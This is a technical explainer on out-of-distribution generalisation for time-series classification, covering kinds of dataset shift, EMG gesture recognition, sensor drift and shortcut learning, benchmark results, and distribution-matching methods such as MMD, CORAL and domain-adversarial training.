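# Out-of-distribution generalisation for non-stationary time series: latent sub-domains, worst-case search and distribution matching

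## Time series, domains and the ways a distribution can shift

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as a heartbeat trace, a sound recording or the output of a motion sensor. Time-series classification assigns a label to such a sequence or to a piece of it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is harder because the classifier must work on recordings whose statistics differ from those of the training recordings, without having seen any of the new ones. The statistics can change with a new wearer, a replacement sensor or a later hour. One family of algorithms, chiefly AdaRNN (2021) and DIVERSIFY (2022), assumes that a single training set already contains several hidden distributions. They search for the split of the data that makes the parts differ most, then train features whose distributions differ as little as possible between those parts.

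### From a recording to labelled windows

Hand-gesture recognition is a convenient example. Surface electromyography (EMG) uses sensors on the skin to measure the electrical activity of contracting muscles. *EMG Data for Gestures* (Krilova, Kastalskiy and colleagues, 2018) contains recordings of 36 people wearing a bracelet with eight sensors around the forearm. Each person performed two series of gestures (rest, fist, wrist flexion, wrist extension, a tilt of the hand to either side and, for some, an open palm), holding each for three seconds and pausing for three seconds in between. The same group used such a bracelet to control a game of Pac-Man in *Latent Factors Limiting the Performance of sEMG-Interfaces* (Lobov, Krilova and colleagues, 2018).

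Most classifiers need inputs of a fixed size, so the usual first step is to slide a window along the recording. Lobov and colleagues sampled each sensor 1,000 times a second and cut windows of 200 milliseconds, starting a new one every 100 milliseconds. A three-second gesture yields 29 windows, each a grid of 8 sensors by 200 samples, and consecutive windows overlap by half. They reduced every window to eight numbers, the root-mean-square amplitude at each sensor, and passed those to a small neural network. *Out-of-Distribution Representation Learning for Time Series Classification* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DIVERSIFY, uses the same window length and step but feeds the whole grid to a convolutional network. In both cases, each window takes the label of the gesture in progress, the classifier outputs one gesture per window, and accuracy is the share of windows it gets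 right.

The choice of 200 milliseconds has some support. *Evaluation of EMG processing techniques using Information Theory* found that 200 milliseconds was the most informative length for static contractions and 300 milliseconds for moving ones. Other researchers had proposed lengths from 60 to 500 milliseconds, reasoning that the signal is roughly stationary over such short periods.

### Stationary and non-stationary series

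A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. Strict stationarity requires the joint distribution of the values at any times $t_1,\dots,t_k$ to be the same as at $t_1+h,\dots,t_k+h$, for every delay $h$. Weak stationarity requires only a constant mean and a covariance between two points that depends only on the gap between them. A series that fails these conditions is non-stationary.

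The statistics of an EMG signal change whenever the wearer changes gesture, which is what the classifier is meant to detect. Changes within a single gesture cause the problems. *Complexity Analysis of Surface Electromyography*, a review of work on muscle fatigue, separates slow causes, such as metabolites building up in the muscle or a change of temperature, from fast ones, such as a sudden change of force or muscle length. The effect of fatigue is well documented. *Muscle Fatigue Investigation Using sEMG Signals* reports that the power of the signal moves towards lower frequencies as the muscle tires. A fist made late in a session therefore looks different from one made early, although both have the same label.

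Windowing changes the form of this problem but does not remove it. The signal drifts very little during 200 milliseconds of a steady contraction, so each window is close to stationary. The drift instead appears as a difference between early and late windows, which are examples in the same training set.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write $P(x,y)$ for the probability of meeting window $x$ together with gesture $y$. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use "dataset shift" for any difference between this joint distribution in training and in testing. The narrower terms depend on which factor changes, and there are two ways to factorise:

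$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

Covariate shift changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y\mid x)$, and label shift changes $P(y)$ but not $P(x\mid y)$. Concept shift changes the relation between $x$ and $y$.

An invented example with one sensor shows the difference. The sensor sits over a muscle that extends the wrist, each window is either "strong" or "weak", and the two gestures are extension and flexion. The classifier has learned from the training data that strong means extension and weak means flexion. The table gives counts per 100 windows.

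| Situation | Extension, strong | Extension, weak | Flexion, strong | Flexion, weak | Accuracy of the learned rule | Best rule for this situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 80% |
| Covariate shift | 16 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 80% | 80% |
| Label shift | 8 | 2 | 18 | 72 | 80% | 90% |
| Concept shift | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 80% |
| Weaker signal | 20 | 30 | 5 | 45 | 65% | 65% |

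Under covariate shift, strong windows have become rare, but a strong window still means extension four times in five, so the learned rule remains the best one. Covariate shift harms predictions when the new inputs fall where the training data were too sparse for the model to learn a reliable rule.

In the label-shift row, the wearer now flexes nine times out of ten. Each gesture produces the same signals as before, but a strong window now comes from extension only 8 times in 26, so the best policy is to answer "flexion" every time. The comparison of shifts in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes explicit that label shift also changes $P(y\mid x)$, so defining concept shift as "any change in $P(y\mid x)$" would include label shift.

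For concept shift, suppose the wearer puts the bracelet on rotated by half a turn, so that the sensor sits over a muscle that flexes the wrist. As in training, half the windows are strong and half the gestures are extensions. The change cannot be detected from the inputs alone, but the rule is now wrong four times in five.

The last row is nearer to what a new wearer brings. Lobov and colleagues explain that fatty tissue conducts muscle potentials poorly and so lowers the amplitude of the signal; here it halves the chance of a strong window for either gesture. $P(x)$ has changed, and so has $P(y\mid x)$: a weak window now means extension 40% of the time, up from 20%. What to call this depends on whom one asks. Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict covariate shift to problems where the input causes the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In EMG the gesture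 causes the signal, and by their definitions a change in $P(x\mid y)$ with $P(y)$ constant is concept shift. (They also collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some contradict each other.)

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that when the input fully determines the label, a change of inputs satisfies the covariate-shift assumption even if the label causes the input. Much of the later argument about invariant features depends on this. One sensor reading of "strong" or "weak" is far from determining the gesture. All eight sensors together come closer, and a feature such as the ratio between extensor and flexor amplitude would not change under a fat layer that weakens both equally. So the same new wearer can cause a concept shift for one set of features and a harmless covariate shift for another.

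### Shift between sources and shift over time

A domain is a set of examples that follow one distribution. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a set of time-series benchmarks, distinguishes source-domains from time-domains. In its smart-watch example, the source-domains are people, whose wrists differ in size and hair, and the time-domains are times of day. Heart rate is usually lower at night, so a monitor that relies on the hour may raise a false alarm when its owner works a night shift.

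Both kinds occur in EMG. Lobov and colleagues found that their network's error varied sixfold between people, from 0.009 to 0.054, while a neural network and a much simpler linear classifier did about equally well on average. The error therefore depended more on who wore the bracelet than on which of these two classifiers was used. Within one person, electrodes slip, skin sweats and muscles tire. *Muscle myography for human–machine interfaces*, a review, describes two experiments in which classifiers got worse each day although the experimenters put the sensors back in the same place every time. The cause is unknown, but possible explanations include declining motivation and fatigue.

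*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), a benchmark for recognising activities from body-worn sensors, defines three shifts between sources (cross-person, cross-position of the sensor and cross-dataset) and one over time. To compare their sizes, it measures distances between the resulting domains with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions agree. On the EMG recordings, the average distance was 0.18 between groups of people and 0.32 between chronological segments, and the shift over time was still larger when the data were normalised differently. On PAMAP2, a dataset of physical activities, which of the two shifts was larger depended on the normalisation.

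The EMG result is suggestive, but it probably overstates the shift over time relative to the shift between people. Each group pools nine people, which averages out much of the difference between individuals. The wearers also made their gestures one after another, so splitting the recordings chronologically may put different gestures into different segments, in which case part of the distance between segments is label shift.

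### Sub-domains that no label marks

A dataset may record which gesture each window shows and still leave out everything else that shaped the signal. Lu and colleagues express this by writing the training distribution as a mixture of $K$ latent domains:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i\,P_i(x,y),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i=1.$$

Each $P_i$ is a joint distribution of windows and gestures, and its weight $\pi_i$ is the share of the data that follows it. Each window has a known label $y$ but an unknown index $i$, which need not match anything recorded during data collection. For example, data from three people may follow two distributions, and one person's data may move through several during a session.

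The training row of the table could be the average of such a mixture. Suppose half its windows come from a wearer with strong signals, whose counts per 100 are 48, 2, 18 and 32 (in the order of the columns), and half from a wearer with weak signals, whose counts are 32, 18, 2 and 48. The average is 40, 10, 10 and 40. Two identical wearers would give the same average, as would countless other pairs. The labelled data therefore do not determine the split, and any method that splits them needs its own criterion. AdaRNN and DIVERSIFY choose the split whose parts differ most. Lu and colleagues tune $K$ by trial. They say the formula only describes the problem, since their algorithm gives each window a sub-domain number without estimating the $P_i$.

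The problem is easier when only the weights in the formula change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines this as sub-population shift, with the same components in training and testing. A classifier that does well on every component also does well under any new weights, because its error is a weighted average of the component errors and cannot exceed the worst of them. Lu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the test distribution does not overlap with the training ones, so a new wearer is a new component.

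### The task, and what the classifier may see

Formally, the learner receives labelled windows from $P_{\text{train}}$ and must choose a classifier $h$ that makes

$$\varepsilon_{\text{test}}(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{test}}}\big[h(x)\neq y\big]$$

as small as possible. The inputs have the same format and the set of gestures is the same, but $P_{\text{test}}\neq P_{\text{train}}$, and the learner sees no sample from $P_{\text{test}}$.

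Since the test distribution is not known in advance, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues state the goal as minimising the worst-case risk over a set $\mathcal{E}$ of possible domains: $\min_f \max_{d\in\mathcal{E}} R_d(f)$, where the risk $R_d(f)$ is the expected loss of predictor $f$ on domain $d$. The solution depends on which domains $\mathcal{E}$ contains. If it includes both the training row and the concept-shift row of the table, the learned rule scores 80% on one and 20% on the other, the opposite rule does the reverse, and a coin toss has the best worst case, with 50% on both. $\mathcal{E}$ therefore has to be restricted, commonly by assuming that certain features, the invariant ones, keep the same relation to the label in every domain, while spurious features predict the label in some domains and mislead in others.

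Several related tasks allow the use of target data. In domain adaptation, the learner trains with recordings from the new wearer, usually without labels. Source-free adaptation also uses the new wearer's unlabelled recordings, but starts from a trained model and no longer has access to the original training data. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model during use, as windows arrive. OOD generalisation, as Lu, Zhu and Wang define it, allows no training or adaptation on the new wearer's data, before or during deployment. This is stricter than much current practice with EMG, where, according to *Low-Density sEMG Four-Finger Recalibration with Limited Calibration Data*, interfaces commonly collect calibration data from each new user to build a personal classifier.

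### Empirical risk minimisation

The standard baseline ignores domains altogether. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the $N$ training windows and picks the classifier with the lowest average loss,

$$\hat R(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(h(x_j),y_j\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The justification is that an average over many independent draws from $P_{\text{train}}$ approximates the expected loss under $P_{\text{train}}$. If $P_{\text{test}}$ is the same distribution, a classifier that does well on a large enough sample should do well in use.

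Both parts of that argument are weaker for time series. Windows that share half their samples are not independent draws. This is the smaller problem, because some error bounds require only that dependence fade as the gap in time grows. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reviews these bounds. They still contain a term for the discrepancy between the training and test distributions, which more data from the wearers in the training set does not reduce. Under pure covariate shift, weighting each window by $P_{\text{test}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$ would correct the average, but estimating that ratio requires inputs from the test domain, which the OOD task forbids.

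By the mixture formula, the expected loss on pooled data is $\sum_i \pi_i R_i(h)$, so ERM weights each sub-domain in proportion to its size. If two sub-domains have weights 0.9 and 0.1, a classifier with 5% error on the large one and 50% on the small one has a pooled error of 9.5%, while a classifier with 10% error on both has a pooled error of 10%. ERM selects the first, which is wrong half the time for a new wearer who resembles the small group.

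## How classifiers fail: synthetic signals and real recordings

ERM can also fail when every training domain is large and the classifier does well on all of them. This happens when a spurious feature predicts the label better than the invariant features do throughout the training data, but its correlation with the label reverses in the test domain. Relying on such a feature is called shortcut learning. The usual example is a set of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the background colour scores well on these photographs but fails on a cow on a beach. Shortcuts are harder to find in a signal because it has no background that a person could point to. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues therefore built an artificial dataset, Spurious-Fourier, in which they know which feature is spurious.

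### A misleading low frequency

Each Spurious-Fourier signal is the sum of a slow wave, at 2 or 4 Hz, and a fast one, at 7 or 9 Hz. The classifier receives half a second of signal, sampled 100 times a second, and assigns one of two labels.

There are two training domains and one test domain, each with 4,000 signals. The high frequency agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three, which makes it the invariant feature. The low frequency agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. These percentages are also the accuracies of the two simplest rules, which predict the label from one frequency alone.

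| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Training average | Test domain | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the low frequency | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% | 60% |
| Follow the high frequency | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

ERM therefore relies on the low frequency. Combining the two frequencies does not improve accuracy if each agrees or disagrees with the label independently of the other. The choice between them matters only when they indicate different labels. The low frequency is right and the high one wrong in $0.85\times0.25=21.25\%$ of the training signals, and the reverse holds in $0.15\times0.75=11.25\%$. The most accurate rule follows the low frequency in every conflict, so it ignores the high one. In the test domain, this rule is right only 10% of the time.

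ERM's measured accuracy was 9.8%, even though the same small recurrent network can tell 7 Hz from 9 Hz. It reached 100% when the signals contained only the high frequency and the labels had no noise. When the network trained on all three domains, its accuracy on the third was 74.5%, because the low frequency then predicts the label correctly only 60% of the time on average and ERM relies on the high one. The training procedure was the same as in the 9.8% run, so the correlations in the training data determined which feature the network learned.

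This is a concept shift in the low frequency. In every domain, half the signals contain the 2 Hz wave and half contain the 4 Hz wave, so a feature that encodes only the low frequency has the same distribution across domains. Distribution matching looks for differences between feature distributions, so it cannot detect the shift from that feature alone.

Spurious-Fourier shows that a reversed correlation is enough to make a classifier fail at a task it could otherwise do. Its designers chose the correlation levels of 80, 90 and 10%, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how common or strong such correlations are in real recordings.

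### The same reversal between videos and between frames

In two further tasks, the reversal occurs between sources in the first and along the time axis in the second. Each input is a video of four handwritten digits, coloured red or green. From the second frame on, the classifier must decide whether the sum of the current and previous digits is odd or even. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that read every digit correctly would score 75%. The colour agrees with the label at one of the three rates used for the low frequency.

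In the source version, the colour agrees with the label at a constant rate within each video, which is 80% or 90% for training videos and 10% for test videos. In the time version, the rate changes from frame to frame in the same way for every video. It is 90% in the second frame, 80% in the third and 10% in the fourth, which serves as the test domain. ERM scored about 10% in both versions, although the same architecture reached 98.8% on digits without colour or label noise.

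The two versions differ once the training data include the test domain. In the source version, accuracy on the test domain rises to 68%, slightly below the limit for predicting from the digits alone. In the time version it rises to about 90%, well above that limit. The scores for the three labelled frames were 91%, 81% and 90%, which match what a network would get by following the colour in the first two and inverting it in the last. A frame's position in the video shows which rate applies, so the network can learn a separate rule for each position.

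A regular change over time is therefore easy to learn if the training data cover all of it, but a classifier trained without the fourth frame cannot learn its rule. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues report a gap of 79 points in the time version. A method that relied on the digits alone could recover at most 65 of those points.

### What ERM loses on real recordings

WOODS also contains real recordings, and five of its datasets test classification in a domain absent from training. Two are for sleep staging, where the classifier assigns one of six stages to 30 seconds of brain activity and other signals. In the motor-imagery task, people imagine moving their left or right hand while 48 electrodes on the scalp record for three seconds. Activity recognition uses five seconds of motion data from a phone or watch to distinguish six activities, such as cycling and climbing stairs. The sign-language task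 uses short videos of signs for 64 different words.

For each domain, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained one ERM model without it and another on all domains, then tested both on that domain. They chose this comparison because the gap between training and test domains can overstate how much accuracy is recoverable. In Spurious-Fourier, accuracies of 85% in the training domains and 10% at test would suggest a loss of 75 points, but the invariant feature could recover at most 65.

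| Task | Domain held out | Accuracy with the domain in training | Accuracy without it | Gap | Smallest and largest gap for one domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging | Recording machine | 75.1% | 62.8% | 12.3 | 5.6 to 23.3 |
| Sleep staging | Age group | 72.5% | 67.3% | 5.2 | 3.6 to 8.2 |
| Motor imagery | Laboratory | 73.6% | 64.3% | 9.3 | 6.4 to 12.9 |
| Activity recognition | Device | 93.4% | 84.4% | 9.0 | 0.3 to 18.8 |
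| Sign language | Pair of signers | 86.6% | 53.4% | 33.2 | 24.8 to 41.6 |

All five gaps are real losses, but none has a single known cause. In the first sleep dataset, for example, each of the 41 participants was recorded for one night on one of five machines, so holding out a machine also holds out everyone who used it. The gap is largest for Machine C, where accuracy falls from 63% to 40%. Its five sleepers were 73 years old on average, while the averages for the other machines were between 26 and 37. They were also awake for 28% of the recorded time, compared with 11% for everyone else. The loss on Machine C therefore combines the effects of new equipment, new people, an older age group and a label shift.

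In the second sleep dataset, holding out the sleepers aged 80 to 100 lowered the score by only 5 points, although they were awake 48% of the time and the youngest group 16%. This suggests that age is a small part of the trouble with Machine C, but the second dataset's training data still included people aged 60 to 80, whereas the first dataset has few old sleepers left once Machine C is held out.

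In activity recognition, the two watches account for more than four-fifths of the total loss in accuracy. Accuracy drops by about 18 or 19 points on each watch and by 6 points or less on each of the three phones. A lack of data may explain part of this. When the LG watch is held out, only 370 of the remaining 11,520 recordings come from a watch. A watch also follows the swing of the arm, so the device and its position on the body change together.

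Label shift can be ruled out in the other two datasets, because each pair of signers recorded every word ten times and the three laboratories collected almost equal numbers of left-hand and right-hand trials. In motor imagery, guessing would be right half the time, so the 9-point loss removes about 40% of the classifier's advantage over guessing. In sign language, the higher-scoring model had trained on other videos by the same signers, while the lower-scoring model had only eight other people to learn from. The 33-point gap may therefore be due as much to the small number of signers as to the differences between them.

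WOODS contains two further real datasets in which every domain appears in training, and the gap is measured between average and worst-domain performance. For forecasts of Australian electricity demand, the typical error rises from 232 on average to 397 in the worst calendar domain. Accuracy in recognising emotions in conversation falls from 69.1% on average to 57.7% in the worst domain. These two gaps are weaker evidence of a distribution shift, because some domains may be harder than others.

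When classifiers fail on Spurious-Fourier, the cause is known, but the size of the failure was chosen when the signals were designed. On the real recordings the failure ranges from 5 to 33 points, and the data do not show whether it comes from a shortcut, too few people, a change in the mix of labels or signals that are harder to classify.

These results date from 2022–23. According to Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, no large pretrained models for time series existed then, and the specialised algorithms they tested alongside ERM gained little on the real datasets. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 still show gaps of similar size.

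### The same person on another day

Gesture recognition allows a cleaner comparison because the experimenter can keep the person and equipment the same and change only the time of recording. Qiu, Liu and Ye (2025), in *Influence of electrode placement on the recognition of different gesture categories*, analysed EMG recordings of 20 people who repeated the same session on two consecutive days. A support vector machine classified 11 simple finger and wrist movements. With electrodes near the wrist, its accuracy was 98.6% when the training and test movements came from the same day. It fell to 79.7% on the same person's second day and to 75.5% on a new person.

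Performance therefore fell by 19 points when the classifier was tested on the same person the next day and by 23 points when it was tested on a new person, even though the experimenters used anatomical landmarks to put the electrodes back in the same place. The comparison slightly favours the new-person classifier, which was trained on data from 19 people rather than one. Even so, a personal classifier trained the day before was hardly better than a general one trained on other people.

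The loss was larger still in *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding*, by Odeyemi and Zhang (2026). Ten people performed seven grasps and a rest position on two days, with the electrodes removed in between. A Transformer with 3.3 million parameters labelled 84.7% of the windows correctly within the first session and 55.0% in the second. With a majority vote over all the windows of a grasp, its macro-F1 score (an average over gestures that balances missed gestures against false detections) fell from 0.978 to 0.688. An older linear classifier, trained separately for each person, fell from 0.861 to 0.540.

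Individual scores changed by very different amounts, which the averages don't show. One participant's score fell from 0.969 to 0.907 and another's from 0.941 to 0.446. All ten scored at least 0.94 in the first session, so those scores were little help in predicting who would do badly on the second day. Odeyemi and Zhang list the likely causes as small shifts in the electrodes, drier or wetter skin and a different elbow position, but they did not vary these separately.

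One of their experiments narrows down the form of the change. They rescaled the features of the second session so that each had the same mean and variance as in the first. This requires unlabelled data from the new session, so it falls outside the OOD task. The score rose for every person, but the average rose only from 0.688 to 0.717, a tenth of the drop caused by the change of session. Most of the drop must therefore come from something other than a shift in the mean or variance of individual features, at least in the layer where they made the correction.

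Studies differ widely in how fast accuracy decays over longer periods. In *Multiday EMG-Based Classification of Hand Motions with Deep Learning Techniques*, Zia ur Rehman, Waris and colleagues (2018) followed seven people for 15 consecutive days. Each wore an armband with eight sensors and performed six hand movements and a rest position in two sessions a day. For each of the 105 pairs of days, the researchers trained the classifiers on one day and tested them on the other, then swapped the two. The mean error was 9.8% for a convolutional network and 14.7% for a linear classifier.

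That is much milder than the 45% error per window in Odeyemi and Zhang's experiment. Zia ur Rehman and colleagues marked where the armband should sit, trained on a full day of data (two sessions), and asked participants for whole-hand and wrist movements instead of different grasps. Any of these could explain the difference. Their participants also had two weeks of practice, which may have made the movements more consistent.

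Older results point to a steeper decline. *Adaptive Lower Limb Pattern Recognition for Multi-Day Control* describes a 12-day study in which accuracy dropped by up to 10% a day and levelled off after the eighth day, by which time it was too low to control a prosthesis. In another study, of one person over 21 days, the accuracy of some classifiers fell by almost 40%. A plateau would be consistent with a classifier that relies partly on features specific to one day and partly on features that last, but 12 days is a short time in which to judge whether accuracy has levelled off.

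Implanted electrodes help to separate the possible causes because they cannot slip on the skin or dry out. *Stable, simultaneous and proportional 4-DoF prosthetic hand control via synergy-inspired linear interpolation* reports up to ten months of stable control of a prosthetic hand without retraining. *Long-term upper-extremity prosthetic control using regenerative peripheral nerve interfaces* tested a larger set of hand movements with two participants and three kinds of classifier, also without recalibration. Accuracy showed a small but statistically significant decline in five of the six combinations of participant and classifier.

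The contact between electrode and skin is therefore probably the main cause of decay in surface recordings. Some decline remains even without that contact, so changes in the muscles or in how people perform the movements seem to contribute too. The evidence comes from very few patients, and those in the ten-month study were steering the hand in real time, so they could adjust their movements to compensate for the controller's small errors.

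### Sensors that drift, and the shortcuts they create

Sensors themselves can also change over time. A metal-oxide gas sensor responds to gases that react with its surface, which ages and becomes contaminated over months. A public dataset by Vergara and colleagues contains 13,910 measurements of six gases, made with 16 such sensors over 36 months and divided into ten consecutive batches. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports that accuracy on this dataset fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 89% when the classifier was trained on nine batches and tested on the remaining one. In most of these tests, the training data came from both before and after the held-out batch. A deployed classifier can learn only from past data, so its task is harder.

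Drift can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) examined another dataset by Vergara and colleagues, with 18,000 recordings of ten gases in a wind tunnel over 16 months. At least 17 publications had used it to compare gas classifiers. Dennler and colleagues found from the time stamps in the file names that the gases had been recorded one after another in blocks, often weeks apart, instead of in random order. Because the sensors drifted between blocks, their resting level indicated the approximate date and therefore the gas.

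They tested this with the first tenth of a second of each recording, about 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. A linear classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy, where guessing would have given about 10%. Subtracting the initial sensor level, a standard correction for drift, removed the information at the start, but accuracy was clearly above chance again five seconds into the recording, about 15 seconds before the release. The sensors also drift within a recording, and the pattern of that drift changes over the months.

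This is the nearest real counterpart to Spurious-Fourier. There was no gas in the tunnel, so the classifier can only have used the state of the sensors. Releasing the gases in a different order would expose the problem. The usual random split into training and test recordings would not, because both parts contain recordings from the same blocks.

Dennler and colleagues also looked for a less affected part of the dataset. They kept three gases recorded close together in time, dropped the worst-affected sensor and used a different sensor board. After correction, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33% until the gas arrived, then rose to slightly above 60%. On the full dataset, accuracy is close to 100% for ten gases. The board's position may explain part of the difference, since it probably received less gas there, but the earlier publications very likely overestimated how well their methods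 recognise gases.

Medical data can combine both effects. In *Breath-Dx* (Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues, 2026), a device with 17 gas-sensing channels analysed one breath sample from each of 1,234 people. The samples were collected over 13 weeks at two clinics with the same device. *Breath-Dx* compares a random split of the patients with one in which the test patients came from weeks absent from training. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease receives a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

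| Condition | AUC, random division | AUC, unseen weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.812 | 0.746 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.831 | 0.767 |
| Hepatitis | 0.751 | 0.698 |
| Healthy | 0.674 | 0.600 |

Overall, Poddiakov and colleagues put the loss at 0.05 to 0.12. They attribute it to sensor drift, for which they have direct evidence. A model given only the raw sensor data could predict on which of 71 days a sample was taken, with a median error of two to three days. It relied mainly on the sensors' resting level, which the researchers tried to suppress by rescaling each recording before they classified diseases.

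The drop in AUC may nevertheless have two causes. Drift can make a classifier less accurate in a new week, and a classifier tested on unseen weeks also loses a shortcut. The clinics did not recruit the patient groups evenly over time. All the tuberculosis patients, for example, came from the second clinic in the last two weeks. When the data are divided at random, a classifier can therefore gain accuracy by recognising the week rather than the disease. The score on unseen weeks is the better estimate of how the device would perform in a clinic, whichever cause is larger.

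Dennler and colleagues could expose the shortcut because they knew of a period when the true signal was absent. Sound recordings seldom include such a period. If two sounds often occur together in the training data, a classifier may use one to detect the other. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) search for such cases by isolating the stretches of audio that account for a classifier's decisions. Audio-language models then describe each stretch, and a language model collects the concepts that recur. The researchers tested the method on datasets in which they controlled whether a spurious correlation was present.

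This kind of work is at an early stage for time series in general. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) observe that most existing studies of shortcuts rely on external attributes such as gender or patient group. Their method looks for shortcuts at individual points of a series and needs neither test data nor a clean set of training classes. A hidden change of sensor state, like the one in the wind tunnel, has no such attribute to check against unless somebody kept the time stamps.

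## Distribution matching and the error bounds behind it

In the wind-tunnel recordings, a classifier could identify the gas before any gas arrived, because the state of the drifting sensors indicated the date, and therefore the gas. Features that followed the same distribution on every date would not have indicated the date. Distribution matching trains a network towards such features.

The network has two parts. A feature extractor $\varphi$ (the backbone) turns a window $x$ into a vector of features $z=\varphi(x)$, and a classifier $c$ predicts the label from $z$. The common objective, as *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) sets it out, adds a penalty to the training error:

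$$\min_{\varphi,c}\;\hat R(c\circ\varphi)+\alpha\, d\big(\varphi(P_1),\varphi(P_2)\big).$$

Here $\varphi(P_i)$ is the distribution of the features in domain $i$, $d$ measures how different two distributions are, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. In domain adaptation, from which most of these methods come, $P_1$ is the labelled training domain (the "source") and $P_2$ is the unlabelled domain where the model will be used (the "target"). In OOD generalisation, the penalty compares the training domains with each other. We assume for now that these domains are known, for example because each wearer is one domain.

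### Matching averages: MMD and CORAL

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the largest gap between two domains in the average value of a function $f$, where $f$ ranges over a limited class:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\|f\|\le 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}f(z)-\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}f(w)\Big).$$

The class has to be rich enough that the MMD is zero only for equal distributions, but restricted enough that an estimate from a sample settles quickly. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008), an earlier paper on the same test, meets both demands with functions built from a kernel $k(z,w)$, a formula that scores how similar two feature vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|z-w\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for distant ones. With a kernel there is no need to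 search for $f$, because the squared MMD reduces to three averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(w,w')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,w),$$

with $z,z'$ drawn from one domain and $w,w'$ from the other. It is large when windows resemble others from their own domain more than they resemble windows from the other domain. During training, one computes these averages on a batch from each domain, multiplies the result by $\alpha$ and adds it to the classification loss.

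Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares covariance matrices instead. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compute the covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ of the $m$ features in the two batches and use the loss

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4m^2}\,\|C_1-C_2\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all entries. Its effect is easiest to follow with a single feature. For a batch of $n$ windows from domain 1, the gradient with respect to one window's feature $z$ is $(C_1-C_2)(z-\bar z)/(n-1)$, where $\bar z$ is the batch average. If the feature varies more in domain 1, a step against the gradient moves every window of domain 1 towards its average. In domain 2 the sign is opposite, and the step spreads the windows out.

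Neither penalty is useful alone. Sun and Saenko point out that a network could map every window to the same point, which would make the CORAL loss zero but classification impossible. They chose $\alpha$ so that the classification loss and the CORAL loss were about equal at the end of training. When they set $\alpha$ to zero in an experiment on photographs of office objects, the distance between the source and target covariances grew to at least 100 times its value with the penalty.

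The two measures respond to different changes. In the table below, the feature in domain 1 is −1 in half the windows and 1 in the other half. The Gaussian kernel has $\sigma=1$.

| Feature values in domain 2 | What differs | MMD², kernel $zw$ | MMD², Gaussian kernel | CORAL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, half each | Mean | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −2 and 2, half each | Spread | 0 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
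| 0 in three quarters, −2 and 2 in an eighth each | Shape only | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

With the simple kernel $zw$, the MMD compares only means. Sun and Saenko describe their method as more powerful than matching means, but the covariance loss subtracts the means first, so by itself it misses a shift like the one in the first row. The last row changes neither mean nor variance, so both losses miss it. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL captures only second-order statistics. The Gaussian kernel detects all three differences but requires a choice of $\sigma$.

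### A domain discriminator and a reversed gradient

A third approach replaces the fixed formula with a second classifier. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) describe in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, a discriminator receives the features $z$ and outputs a probability $p$ that the window comes from domain 1. Its loss is

$$L_d=-s\log p-(1-s)\log(1-p),$$

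where $s$ is 1 for windows from domain 1 and 0 for the others. The discriminator's parameters change so as to lower $L_d$. The feature extractor's parameters change so as to lower the classification loss $L_y$ and raise $L_d$, in other words to minimise $L_y-\alpha L_d$. If even a well-trained discriminator does no better than guessing, the features no longer indicate the domain.

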